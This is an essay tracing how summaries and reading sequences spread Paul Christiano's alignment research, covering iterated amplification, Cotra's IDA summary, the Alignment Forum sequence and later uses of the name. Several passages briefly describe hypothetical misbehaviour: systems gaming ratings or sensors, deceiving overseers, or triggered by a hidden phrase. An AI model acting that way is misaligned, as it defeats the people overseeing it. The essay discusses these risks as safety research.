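# How summaries, reading sequences and surveys spread Paul Christiano's alignment ideas

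## Christiano's blog posts and why other people began to explain them

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, who did his PhD in the theory group at UC Berkeley, is one of the field's best-known researchers. In May 2024 he described himself on his website as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Before that he had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit.

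Many of the ideas behind that reputation first appeared in informal blog posts that many readers found hard to follow. From 2018 onwards, other people, and sometimes Christiano himself, wrote summaries, guides, reading lists and comparisons of them. It is unclear how much this work determined which ideas spread, because the ideas also spread through formal papers and colleagues, and some people may have reached similar ideas independently.

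Christiano's blog, ai-alignment.com, began on the publishing site Medium under the name "AI control". He described it as "Speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems", according to *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, supported the work with a grant.

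### How iterated amplification works

The blog centres on iterated amplification, a scheme meant to address a weakness in the usual way of training AI systems on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate what a system does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano lists two ways it may fail. The consequences of an action can be hard to evaluate, and a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm may then act too fast for anyone to correct it. He writes that he had long been interested in iterated amplification as a way to overcome such difficulties.

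*Capability amplification* (2016), one of his posts, gives a small example. A weak question-answering system cannot determine whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it three easier questions, which it can answer: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. It gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together, the person and the system have answered a question that the system could not answer alone. Christiano calls this step amplification.

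Each of the three questions can then split into three more. The one about salt might become questions about what the temperature is, how much salt dissolves in 100 millilitres, and how many times 100 millilitres goes into a litre. The tree now has one question at the top, three in the middle and nine at the bottom, so it takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 answers. A third layer of splitting would bring the total to 40.

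Distillation trains a new model to answer in one call, without running the whole tree. Someone runs the tree on many different top questions and trains the new model on each question and its final answer, leaving out the twelve answers underneath.

Then the cycle starts again, with the new model answering the nine questions at the bottom of a fresh tree. Each of its answers stands in for a tree of 13, so the second round is equivalent to 1 + 3 + 9 × 13 = 121 original answers but still takes only 13 calls. A third round is equivalent to 1,093. These figures assume that the model learns to imitate each tree perfectly.

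Christiano's argument for safety is an induction. It begins with a person, whom one may take as aligned with their own wishes, and it goes through only if three conditions hold in every round:

1. Amplification preserves alignment. A person working with many copies of an aligned assistant must not, as a group, acquire aims that none of them had.
2. Distillation preserves alignment. The trained model must stay well-behaved on inputs unlike those it saw in training, even if it becomes incompetent there.
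3. The amplified overseer is capable enough to supervise its successor. If amplification stalls at some level of ability, every later model stalls there too.

He did not claim to have shown any of these. In March 2017 he wrote that a small chance of error in each round might grow exponentially over many rounds. He called the second condition, which he discussed under "robustness", the largest technical uncertainty. He still thought there was a chance, perhaps as high as 50%, that the basic strategy would eventually work for one important class of learning systems.

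The scheme also had to add little overhead, since developers might otherwise skip it. Suppose the safety measures slow training by 10%, and training requires one consultation with the overseer for every 10,000 calls to the model. If each consultation uses 1,000 times the resources of a model call, the total overhead is 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%, which Christiano said he would be happy with.

### Four ideas around the scheme

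HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the tree that results if people never stop splitting questions into smaller ones. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how the same person would answer, given the same machine. Christiano defined it in January 2016 as his best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". Nobody could build it, but it is the ideal that repeated amplification is supposed to approach.

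Approval-direction is older than amplification. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead looks for whatever action best brings about some outcome. Christiano hoped that mistakes would do less damage with approval-direction, because an agent with a careless overseer would be lazy or useless, while an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users. But an approval-directed agent playing chess would choose moves that look good to the overseer, which may not be good moves. Amplification offers a remedy by making the overseer smarter. Christiano restated approval-direction in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* about a year after first proposing it. A much later post by another writer, *"Act-based approval-directed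 agents", for IDA skeptics*, treats approval-direction and iterated amplification as separate foundations of Christiano's programme, so a reader may doubt amplification and still accept approval-direction.

Christiano uses "alignment" in a narrow sense, known as intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples because they mistakenly believe the operator likes them is still aligned, even if the operator wanted oranges. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful, but not more aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise", since nobody had a clear account of what it means for a machine to try, or of what a person wants.

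Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small pieces and do the pieces separately. Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board, ran a project of that name and described it publicly in 2018. Each participant saw one question in an isolated workspace, for perhaps 15 minutes, and could pass sub-questions to others. Arithmetic splits easily, but it is much less clear how to split problems for which people normally build up concepts over months. Christiano had described a hard case in *Capability amplification*, in which workers who each have one day and have never studied calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity. No single worker could understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across all of them. If that is impossible, there is a limit to what HCH can do, and to what any system trained to approximate it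 can do.

### Why the posts were hard to enter

Newcomers met these ideas in no fixed order and under changing names. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano says he had earlier called the process "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification" but now found both terms too broad. Three months later, Christiano (2017) presented slides on "Bootstrapping reward functions for RL", which pointed to code for something called ALBA. By March he was writing about "benign model-free RL". He said that post overlapped extensively with the one on ALBA, and he hoped it would be much clearer.

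The names added to the confusion because they were not quite synonyms. Capability amplification is half of the cycle, ALBA is one implementation of the whole cycle, and benign model-free RL is the intended result (reinforcement learning, or RL, that does not act against its users). Readers could mistake them for rival proposals or for different names for the same thing. Critics had to choose which one to address. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, an outside assessment, focuses on ALBA.

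*Iterated amplification*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, gives a rough measure of how much terminology Christiano's readers had to learn. Rice, an outside reader, listed the terms Christiano often used in 28 entries, several of which combine two or three variants. The list includes "informed oversight", "prosaic AI" and "optimization daemons".

Even the word "alignment" had changed meaning. Christiano explains in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* that he first called his subject "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and used "the alignment problem" for building systems that share human values. He switched after some people objected to "control". A reader who missed the change could also misread his estimates. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview by a group that studies the future of AI, he guessed that failures of alignment would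 reduce the future's expected value by about 10%. He immediately added that this left out most of what people normally worry about. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he still specified that by "alignment" he meant intent alignment.

The blog format also made the ideas harder to follow. The posts linked heavily to one another, and not always in order. Some contained corrections. In a note above one section of the post on approval-directed agents, Christiano says he no longer agrees with its conclusions. When he introduced the Alignment Forum's reading sequence in 2018, he recommended it to people who wanted something more structured than the blog.

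Even careful readers misunderstood Christiano's ideas. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) sets out to clear up common misunderstandings, and Zhu reports that his own earlier drafts contained serious errors, which Christiano asked him to correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a sceptic about the scheme, complained in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) of "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might have in mind. He could find no single setting of those variables under which the whole scheme worked, and if he was right, no explainer could have fixed the problem. Some of the obscurity came from the ideas themselves, since Christiano described iterated amplification that year as a research programme still short of a worked-out solution.

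Other people began explaining Christiano's scheme in earnest in the spring of 2018. LessWrong's index of posts on it, *Iterated Amplification*, lists nine by people other than Christiano between 5 March and 11 July. The first is a link to Ajeya Cotra's summary, which called the scheme Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA). Another is titled "My confusions with Paul's Agenda". Confusion was probably not the only motive, since Christiano offered a prize on 8 March for problems with his approach, and several of the nine posts are critiques.

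### The successive agendas

Anyone explaining Christiano's work was also aiming at a moving target.

| Date | Agenda | Central proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Approval-directed agents | The agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly |
| 2016 | ALBA and capability amplification | Build a stronger overseer out of many calls to a weaker system |
| 2017 | Benign model-free RL | Alternate amplification with robust training to get safe, competitive agents |
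| 2018 | Iterated amplification | The same cycle under a settled name |
| 2020–21 | Imitative generalization | Train for knowledge, in a form people can read, that helps them make good predictions |
| 2021 | Eliciting latent knowledge | Get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check |
| From 2022 | Heuristic explanations | Find formal but fallible explanations of why a model behaves as it does |

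The approaches in the later rows grew out of limits in the earlier ones. Christiano came to think that a model trained by iterated amplification could not reach some knowledge that other training would produce, and that the usable size of the tree depended on how capable the models were. Imitative generalization was a response to both problems. When a reader asked whether he had moved to a new paradigm, he answered that he saw the two as fairly continuous and would call them training strategies. The next work addressed cases that imitative generalization could not handle.

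### What would show that a retelling mattered

An idea can be popular after an explainer appears even if the explainer did not contribute to its popularity. Four kinds of evidence help show whether it did, but none is enough on its own.

If a name or format first appears in a retelling, later writers who use it must have taken it from there, directly or indirectly. But the use of a name is evidence only that the label spread. Labels can also spread without an explainer. "HCH", for example, comes from Christiano's own post, where he credits Yudkowsky with suggesting a recursive acronym.

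Testimony from readers is more direct evidence, but scarcer. In the AI Impacts interview, Ronny Fernandez told Christiano that he knew Christiano's views from people who knew him and from some of the blog posts, "but mostly from others". At least one interested reader therefore learned those views largely second-hand. Fernandez did not say whether the others had written anything, so he may have learned more from conversation than from any text.

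If ideas that people retold fared better than ideas they did not, that would be some evidence that retelling helped. Rice's 28 entries include several that few people now mention. But people tend to explain ideas they already think are good, so the retold ideas might have fared better anyway. The difference is stronger evidence when the neglected idea had looked about as promising at the time.

Evidence that others reached Christiano's idea independently counts against the view that retellings spread it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, alternated a slow search with a fast network trained to reproduce the search's results. This is amplification and distillation in outline, but the program's designers were trying to win at Go. Christiano wrote a post on the parallel. Other resemblances are weaker evidence of independent discovery. For example, Ought's question trees closely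 match Christiano's, but he sat on Ought's board.

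## Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary and the name IDA

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote her summary as a guest post for Christiano's blog. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) explained the scheme for readers who knew none of his earlier posts. On 5 March, habryka recommended it on LessWrong as "very understandable and quite compelling" and asked to reprint it in full (habryka, 2018, *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*).

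### The trade-off between alignment and capability

Cotra presents the scheme as the answer to a trade-off. Suppose a developer wants to train an AI personal assistant that could in principle far outperform any human assistant. The available training techniques range from broad to narrow.

Broad techniques leave the system free to find its own strategies, including ones that no person would have thought of. People might reward it according to how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences of its actions, or it might try to infer their deep long-term values from their behaviour. Nobody can specify everything people care about, so the system will be optimising a stand-in for their interests. Cotra warns that even if the stand-in is almost right, the outcome that scores best on it could be disastrous.

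Narrow techniques keep the system close to what people already do. The system might imitate an expert, infer what people want in the near term, or receive a rating for how reasonable each choice looks. This greatly reduces the risk of misalignment, but it stops the system from becoming much better than the people it learns from. Cotra asks how developers could build an aligned AI much more capable than the best humans if they can only align systems that narrowly replicate human behaviour.

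Readers questioned how narrow one of these techniques really is. One asked whether an assistant rewarded for reasonable actions might set up situations that make its actions look good, like a villain who creates a public threat in order to be seen defeating it. Someone suggested basing the reward for each step on the change in V, a person's rating of how good the situation seems. Creating the threat would then cost the assistant as much as removing it gained. But over n steps the rewards add up to

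(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

because the terms in between cancel. An assistant that plans over all n steps is therefore back to making the final situation look as good as possible, which narrow training was supposed to avoid. The answer in the thread was to optimise over short time horizons. So whether a technique counts as narrow depends partly on how far ahead the system plans, a point that Cotra's summary does not cover.

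### The training loop and AlphaGo Zero

In Cotra's example, a human overseer called H trains a first assistant, A[0], by imitation. A[0] is no cleverer than H, but it is faster, and H can run many copies of it. H asks one copy to schedule a client's meetings, another to choose the client's lunch and another to balance the client's budget, then combines the results. Cotra writes this group as Amplify(H, A[0]). Narrow training then produces A[1], which quickly reproduces what the group does, and H works with copies of A[1] in the next round. In general:

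A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The summary still confused some readers. Cotra writes that the amplified group "takes over the role of H as the overseer", and one commenter concluded that the group replaces H from then on. Another commenter pointed out that H is the same human in every round and only the assistants change.

Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and assigns each possible move a probability. A tree search then explores many continuations, guided by those probabilities. Suppose the network gives move A 50% and move B 30%, but the search shows that A leads to trouble and selects B 70% of the time. Training pushes the network towards 70% for B, so the next search starts from better probabilities. Progress stops once the network can predict the search's result.

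Cotra notes where the comparison fails. Tree search is a fixed algorithm, and people understand why it improves on the network's first guess. In her scheme, amplification is an interactive process that people direct, and it may go well or badly depending on how they divide the work. There is also no clear test of whether an assistant has served its client well, whereas the rules of Go determine who won.

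The post also mentions expert iteration, another 2017 method, in which a network learns to imitate a search that it helps to guide. Christiano had described capability amplification before expert iteration or AlphaGo Zero appeared. Those two methods were developed to produce stronger game-playing programs.

### What Cotra left out

Cotra lists three conditions that seem necessary for the scheme to work. Two come from Christiano, who requires that distillation and amplification each preserve alignment. The third is that at least some people can reach arbitrarily high ability by delegating to assistants as intelligent as themselves, given enough time and memory. One reader called this a "very interesting assumption" and asked whether anyone had researched it. Cotra says Ought was gathering evidence on the second and third conditions.

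Cotra's third condition differs from Christiano's, which requires the amplified overseer to be capable enough, in each round, to supervise the particular model it is training. Readers who knew only Cotra's list would miss the danger that a team able to solve any problem eventually could still fail Christiano's condition, if the model in training could already deceive it.

Cotra's summary doesn't mention HCH, approval-directed agents or any of Christiano's earlier names for the scheme. It also omits his worry that small errors might grow over many rounds, and his estimate of the chance of success. Cotra says that a finished system should cost about as much to run as an ordinary one, but that she had not explored whether training would be affordable. She does present the scheme as incomplete, calling it a template with "slots" for procedures that nobody had fully specified and that relied on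 abilities AI systems did not yet have.

She also leaves open what kind of training distillation uses, and at least one reader thought the scheme's safety depended on this. He considered the case where each new model imitates a person with two copies of the previous model, and where A[0] can do nothing useful. A[1] then imitates one person, A[2] imitates three and A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. He thought this version was safe because he thought imitation was safe, but he thought the scheme was unsafe if the person and the copies instead give the new model a reward to maximise. He asked for separate names for the two designs, which are both called "IDA".

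Cotra's summary seems to retain one inaccuracy, the assumption that A[0] will have nearly human-level abilities, though she acknowledges that imitation learning could not yet achieve this. A later commenter called the assumption misleading, citing a discussion in which Christiano told a reader, Vladimir Slepnev, that he would probably correct it, but the commenter found the same wording in both published versions. The assumption could mislead readers who doubt that imitation can produce a near-human assistant. They would reject Cotra's version at the first step, although Christiano's own example starts with a system that cannot work out whether salt or sugar dissolves better.

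### Where the name came from

Cotra gave Christiano's scheme the name IDA. Her opening sentence describes the scheme, "which I call Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA) here". Christiano continued to call it iterated amplification, so the scheme had two names.

The mismatch still caused confusion two years later. Chi (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, used Christiano's shorter name for the method in the title and "IDA" in the text, and a reader asked why the abbreviation had a D. Chi replied that she had seen "IDA" more often, although lately people mostly seemed to write "iterated amplification".

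Another reader found Cotra's name for the scheme more informative than Christiano's because it included the word "distillation." He had first understood the scheme as solving hard problems by splitting them up, which he thought would be far too slow for a product that people use. From "distillation" he understood that the splitting happens during training and that the finished model answers directly.

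Chi found Cotra's post easy to understand but limited in scope, and thought the same of a video about the scheme by Robert Miles, who makes videos on AI safety. People still linked to Cotra's post every year from 2018 to 2025. The copy on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists 24 posts and comments that link to it, though this doesn't show how many of the writers learned the idea there.

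### Leike and Christiano in November 2018

A discussion of DeepMind's agenda for recursive reward modeling gives better evidence of who learned from the post. In that method, people rate an AI system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system is trained to get high predicted ratings. People then use the trained system to help them rate another system on a harder task.

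When a reader asked how this related to Christiano's agenda, Jan Leike, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the method, answered, "I'm not entirely sure." He said other people seemed to struggle with the agenda too, and that the clearest accounts he knew were Cotra's post and OpenAI's 2018 paper on iterated amplification. As he understood it, amplification included recursive reward modeling, factored cognition, AlphaGo and debate (in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge), and it was not obvious to him what it excluded.

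Leike was working on the same problem at a leading laboratory, and one of the two texts he recommended was Cotra's retelling. This is good evidence that her post helped experts as well as newcomers. But it did not settle what the agenda was, since Leike still could not say how the scheme fitted into Christiano's wider plans. He also had other sources, as he and his colleagues had consulted Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought while working on their paper.

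Christiano replied that recursive reward modeling fitted his framework, but that, as he understood it, DeepMind's researchers had arrived at it "mostly independently". He thought training strategies would quite likely take this form "even if people never read anything I write", and noted that AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration had come out at around the same time. He had meant the concept mainly as a tool for analysis and hoped he had not made it harder for others to get credit.

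Christiano's account is more believable because he was giving up credit he could have claimed, but he was describing other people's thinking, and he hedged. The two groups were also connected. Leike and Christiano had both worked on a 2017 paper about training AI systems from human preferences, and recursive reward modeling extends that approach. This shared work may explain the resemblance better than either Cotra's post or coincidence.

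His prediction about training strategies is well supported for the loop itself, since AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration both used it. But neither project required checking whether a human overseer's aims survive each round, so they aren't evidence that other researchers would have reached the safety conditions. A framework as broad as Leike thought this one was will also match a lot of independent work, whoever wrote about it first.

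### A retelling of the retelling

The safety conditions were also easier to leave out of a retelling than the loop. After DeepMind announced Gato, a single model for many kinds of task, in May 2022, a newcomer to alignment wrote a forum post explaining Gato and Cotra's summary together. The post uses the example of a writer with a fast but untalented AI friend. The writer asks the friend for small pieces of a novel, often several times, and keeps the best versions. Training the friend on those versions improves its first attempts, and after many rounds it can write a good book from one line of instructions.

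Cotra had called the scheme "notably similar" to AlphaGo Zero, but the post said that DeepMind had used IDA to train AlphaGo Zero, and presented this as proof that IDA worked. The author also described amplification more loosely than Cotra had. When a reader doubted that twenty physicists could have come up with relativity by dividing up the problem, the author answered that a thousand scientists would have a better chance of a lucky insight. Making many attempts and keeping the best is a different method from splitting a question into parts, and it works only if someone can recognise the best attempt.

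Cotra kept the central caveat, writing that IDA was still theoretical as an alignment plan because nobody knew how to amplify and distil a system while keeping it aligned.

### IDA as a way to build more capable models

By 2025 people were using the name for ways of making AI systems more capable. In February, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) described iterated distillation and amplification as a possible route to "a form of recursive self-improvement". Two months later a San Francisco start-up announced that it had trained language models this way.

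The start-up was Deep Cogito, and its models had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its announcement, *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), describes IDA as two repeated steps. The model first uses more computation to reach a better answer, for example by reasoning at length, checking answers or sampling several responses. Training then builds the improved ability into the model's own parameters.

These are Cotra's two steps without her human overseer, H, who is in charge of every amplification in her version. Here the model does the extra work. The announcement calls IDA an "alignment strategy" but does not require either step to preserve alignment, and the benchmarks it cites as proof that IDA works measure ability. Like Deep Cogito, Cotra wanted systems to surpass the people who train them, but she also wanted them to keep those people's values.

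The announcement cites two references for IDA. Clay-Atlas (2025), a personal blog, traces the method to OpenAI's 2018 paper. But that paper calls it iterated amplification, so Deep Cogito must have taken the longer name, directly or indirectly, from Cotra. Cotra had written that AlphaGo Zero's network "learns to directly guess the results of running MCTS", meaning the tree search. Deep Cogito's next release announcement, *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), from July, says a model should be able to "directly guess the results of running reasoning". The wording is so similar that someone at the company had probably read her post. The training method is harder to trace, because both announcements also use AlphaGo as a model.

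The technology site VentureBeat reported that Drishan Arora, the company's chief executive, described IDA, a name then seven years old, as a novel alternative to RLHF. The article did not mention Cotra or Christiano.

In the July release, Deep Cogito put more weight on the term "iterative policy improvement". It reported that its largest model needed 60% shorter chains of reasoning than the rival model DeepSeek R1, which it attributed to better intuition about where to search. It also acknowledged a need for reliable ways to supervise systems much smarter than humans, which is close to the problem Christiano started with, but did not present IDA as the solution. By November, descriptions of Deep Cogito's models did not always mention IDA. *Cogito v2.1 671B*, from the hosting company Together AI, describes the model as built on IDA, while OpenRouter's *Cogito v2.1 671B* (2025) says it was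 trained by self-play with reinforcement learning and does not mention IDA.

*AI 2027*, an AI scenario published in April 2025, uses the term in a similar way. In the story, IDA is one of two breakthroughs in March 2027 that turn a fictional company's Agent-2 into Agent-3, a superhuman coder. Agent-3 thinks for longer, uses tools or consults other AIs, and reinforcement learning then trains it to reach the same conclusions faster. The training data include whether each research attempt succeeded. Rewarding results is closer to the broad techniques Cotra warned about than to the narrow ones she recommended.

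| | Cotra | Deep Cogito, April 2025 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the amplifying | A person with many copies of the model | The model, using more computation | The model, with more time, tools or other AIs |
| How distillation works | Narrow training to reproduce the group's results | Training the improved ability into the model's parameters | Reinforcement learning on the amplified reasoning |
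| Must alignment survive each step? | Yes, in both steps | No such condition | No such condition |

In *AI 2027*, the company's safety team tries to align Agent-3 a month after the breakthrough, using methods other than IDA. The explanation of IDA credits only Ord by name, for a diagram, but *AI 2027* also links to Cotra's post and the OpenAI paper, which describe the earlier version. One critic objected to citing the OpenAI paper beside a remark about "minor successes" in self-improvement for general intelligence, because the paper had tested its method on only five narrow algorithmic tasks. Another commenter replied that the remark was background, not evidence for the forecast.

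Readers could still learn the original meaning of IDA by asking on the alignment forums. When someone writing a review asked there for its core ideas, the answer was that IDA starts with an aligned system, such as a human, and that the important thing is for both amplification and distillation to preserve alignment.

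## The Alignment Forum reading sequence of 2018 and 2019

Both texts that Leike recommended in November 2018 became entries in *Iterated Amplification*, a reading sequence that Christiano began publishing the same month. On LessWrong and its sister sites, a sequence is a set of posts in a fixed reading order. This one has a preface and 22 posts in five parts. Twenty of the posts are under Christiano's name, and Cotra and Andreas Stuhlmüller wrote one each.

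Christiano chose and ordered the posts himself, and most had already appeared on his blog. Because he also wrote nearly all the explanations, the sequence is a test of how a fixed order and a new venue could help spread his ideas, rather than how explanations by other people could.

### The launch of the Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team announced a beta version of the AI Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The new forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had built and maintained for two years. The old posts moved to the new site, according to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018). The LessWrong team wanted a wider scope than agent foundations, the mathematical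 study of idealised agents. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* called agent foundations one particular paradigm and said the old site had made it hard to bring in new researchers.

The AI Alignment Forum's team listed Christiano's blog in its launch FAQ among the places that already published alignment research. They argued that none of these places was set up for discussion among the 50 to 100 people working in the field. The forum had about that many members, who could post and comment directly. Everything on the forum also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and members could promote those comments to the forum.

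The team had also asked people invited to the beta what they wanted to read, and 34 replied. On the survey's scale, 3 meant one post every month or two and 5 meant a third of all posts. Clearer explanations of earlier research averaged 3.7, below new theoretical work (4.4), new machine-learning work (4.2) and informal discussion of research agendas (4.1). Respondents wanted some explanation of earlier work but more new research, and most of Christiano's posts were not new.

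The forum opened with three sequences that the team hoped would become a major route into the field. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*. Rohin Shah, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, compiled *Value Learning*, and Christiano compiled the third, on iterated amplification. The team planned to publish about one post a day from the three sequences for six to eight weeks, but Christiano's took much longer. LessWrong's *Iterated amplification* index dates its preface to 10 November 2018 and its second-last post to 6 February 2019, more than 14 weeks after the forum's launch. No posts in the sequence appeared between 5 December and 6 January, midway through the part describing the scheme.

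### The five parts

Christiano expected his readers to want more structure than the blog offered and a fairly detailed understanding of iterated amplification. He wanted the sequence to give them enough background to follow most public discussion of the scheme. The sequence was more demanding than the forum's hopes for newcomers might suggest. He expected the posts to be easier for people who knew some machine learning and statistics and had read other work on alignment.

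| Part | Posts | Purpose | Comments on the forum, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | *The Steering Problem*; *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*; *An unaligned benchmark*; *Prosaic AI alignment* | Say what problem the scheme is for | 81 |
| Basic intuition | *Approval-directed agents*; *Approval-directed bootstrapping*; *Humans Consulting HCH*; *Corrigibility* | Give the informal ideas behind it | 5 |
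| The scheme | *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*; *Benign model-free RL*; *Factored Cognition*; *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*; *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* | Describe it from several angles | 24 |
| What needs doing | *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*; *The reward engineering problem*; *Capability amplification*; *Learning with catastrophes* | Set out the missing pieces | 4 |
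| Possible approaches | *Thoughts on reward engineering*; *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*; *Reliability amplification*; *Security amplification*; *Meta-execution* | Break the missing pieces down and suggest methods | 30 |

*The Steering Problem* is about how to make a hypothetical system with human-level abilities useful, given that nobody can define "useful" the way one can define winning at chess. *An unaligned benchmark* describes a powerful but unsafe kind of AI and how it might go wrong. If a system is rewarded when its observations look good, controlling its sensors may be easier than improving the world. *Prosaic AI alignment* had an earlier version called "Prosaic AI control". In *My recent posts*, a round-up of his blog, Christiano wrote that it argues researchers should first consider the case where AI involves no "unknown unknowns".

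The second part covers the intuitions behind iterated amplification, including approval-direction, HCH and corrigibility, which is an AI's disposition to let people correct it. Christiano thought these intuitions might matter more than the scheme itself, although they were much less formal.

Christiano called the third part the core of the sequence. Its first four posts describe variants of the same idea, and he advised readers to concentrate on whichever they found clearest and skim the others. Cotra's comes first, followed by *Benign model-free RL*, Stuhlmüller's account of Ought's work, and the OpenAI paper. Only *Benign model-free RL* came from Christiano's blog. Grouping the posts helped with the confusion over names, because readers who had met "IDA" and "benign model-free RL" separately could now see that they belonged to one scheme. Christiano did this by adding a short note and changing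 the order of the posts, without rewriting any of them.

Christiano presents iterated amplification as an outline with three gaps, to be filled by methods for reward learning, amplification and robustness. The fourth part of the sequence begins with a general list of research directions, followed by a post on each gap.

The fifth part suggests ways to fill these gaps. Reliability amplification would reduce the chance that an aligned system fails at random. Security amplification would make it harder to find an input on which the system fails. Christiano's example is an assistant that misbehaves whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". His proposed remedy, meta-execution, never shows a whole sentence to any one copy of the assistant. One copy sees a single word and answers questions about it, and other copies work out the meaning from those answers. Instead of just sending the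 phrase, an attacker would have to create a situation in which the copies are likely to produce it themselves, even though they act partly at random to prevent this. Christiano thought this would probably be quite a bit harder, but he was unsure whether meta-execution could work at all.

### What Christiano left out

The announced plan for *Iterated amplification* was longer than the published sequence. The plan ended with an appendix, Alex Zhu's FAQ, which had sections on the goal of the research, how it would build aligned systems, whether those systems would be useful, and how far the work had got. The published sequence left out this FAQ, an outsider's account of the whole agenda.

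Two other planned posts, "Approval-maximizing representations" and "Universality and security amplification", also did not appear in the sequence. Universality concerns whether a large enough team of people can carry out any reasoning that works, or whether some of it is beyond human understanding. Christiano believed that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depended on a version of universality, but he took it up outside the sequence, in *Towards formalizing universality*.

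The sequence also omits much of the early blog. A LessWrong archive from February 2016 lists 41 of the blog's posts, and only four of those titles recur in the sequence: the steering problem, HCH and the two posts on approval-direction. The other 37 include "Act based agents", "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", "Learn policies or goals?" and "Against mimicry". Christiano wrote most of the posts he selected after the archive was made, so the comparison mainly shows that he preferred his recent work. All four older posts are in the first two parts, where they lead up to the scheme.

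The omission of ALBA, the subject of a later post, is more awkward because Yudkowsky relied on "ALBA" and Cotra's summary for the picture of Christiano's approach in his May 2018 critique, according to MIRI (2018). Someone who turned to the critique after finishing the sequence would have read the summary but not "ALBA".

Christiano also left some of his arguments about strategy out of the sequence. He omitted "Handling destructive technology", a post that tried to explain what AI control would be good for if the world eventually needed a "singleton", a single body able to make decisions for everyone. The sequence did include two posts from the same round-up about how to do the research, one on prosaic AI control and one on meta-execution.

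### Comments and votes

In October 2025, the forum's page for *Iterated amplification* showed 147 comments on the 23 entries. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* had 73 of them, almost half. Six posts had none: *An unaligned benchmark*, *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, *Humans Consulting HCH*, *Benign model-free RL*, the OpenAI paper and *Meta-execution*. *Benign model-free RL* also had the lowest score, 5 points, although Christiano singles it out in his notes as the post that describes the scheme in general form.

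The forum's comment counts leave out much of the public discussion. LessWrong's index covers 18 of the entries, which had 140 comments there in a copy from April 2025. The forum's count for the same 18 was 65, even though it was taken six months later. The difference is probably comments by non-members that nobody promoted to the forum. *Humans Consulting HCH* had no comments on the forum but nine on LessWrong. Neither count includes people who read without commenting, or discussion of the posts elsewhere.

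The posts on either side of *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* came out in the same week on the same site, but one got two comments and the other got none, so venue and order don't explain why it did so well. Unlike them, it proposed a meaning for the word that gave the field its name, and people could argue about that without understanding amplification.

Much of the discussion began with a comment in which Shah contrasted two ways of dividing the problem of building AI that does what people want. The first is to define the desired behaviour and then work out how to produce it. The second, which is how he read Christiano's post, is to build a system that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah preferred the second because it isolates the urgent part. A well-meaning system could still make mistakes, but it seemed much less likely to cause human extinction.

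Wei Dai, another commenter, found the division useful but disagreed about what was urgent. He considered it crucial to help people understand their own values and to protect those values from manipulation by other AIs, though the division counts both as competence. He also thought that MIRI's broader use of "alignment" came first, so listeners might misunderstand anyone who called alignment the most urgent problem. Christiano disputed the history but conceded that a definition was a bad place to rank research problems, and that he should not have called the excluded ones "much less urgent".

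Shah's comment impressed some readers more than the post did. habryka thought the comment might deserve its own post. When LessWrong users later reviewed the best posts of 2018, someone nominated *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* "primarily for Rohin's comment", which they found very illuminating. Publishing on the forum had prompted Shah to explain the idea in his own words where Christiano and his critics could respond, which a rearranged blog could not have done.

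More than 50 posts and comments had linked to the definition by September 2026, about twice as many as GreaterWrong lists for Cotra's summary. The count overstates how many people adopted the definition independently, since about a quarter of the links come from the Alignment Newsletter, which Shah wrote.

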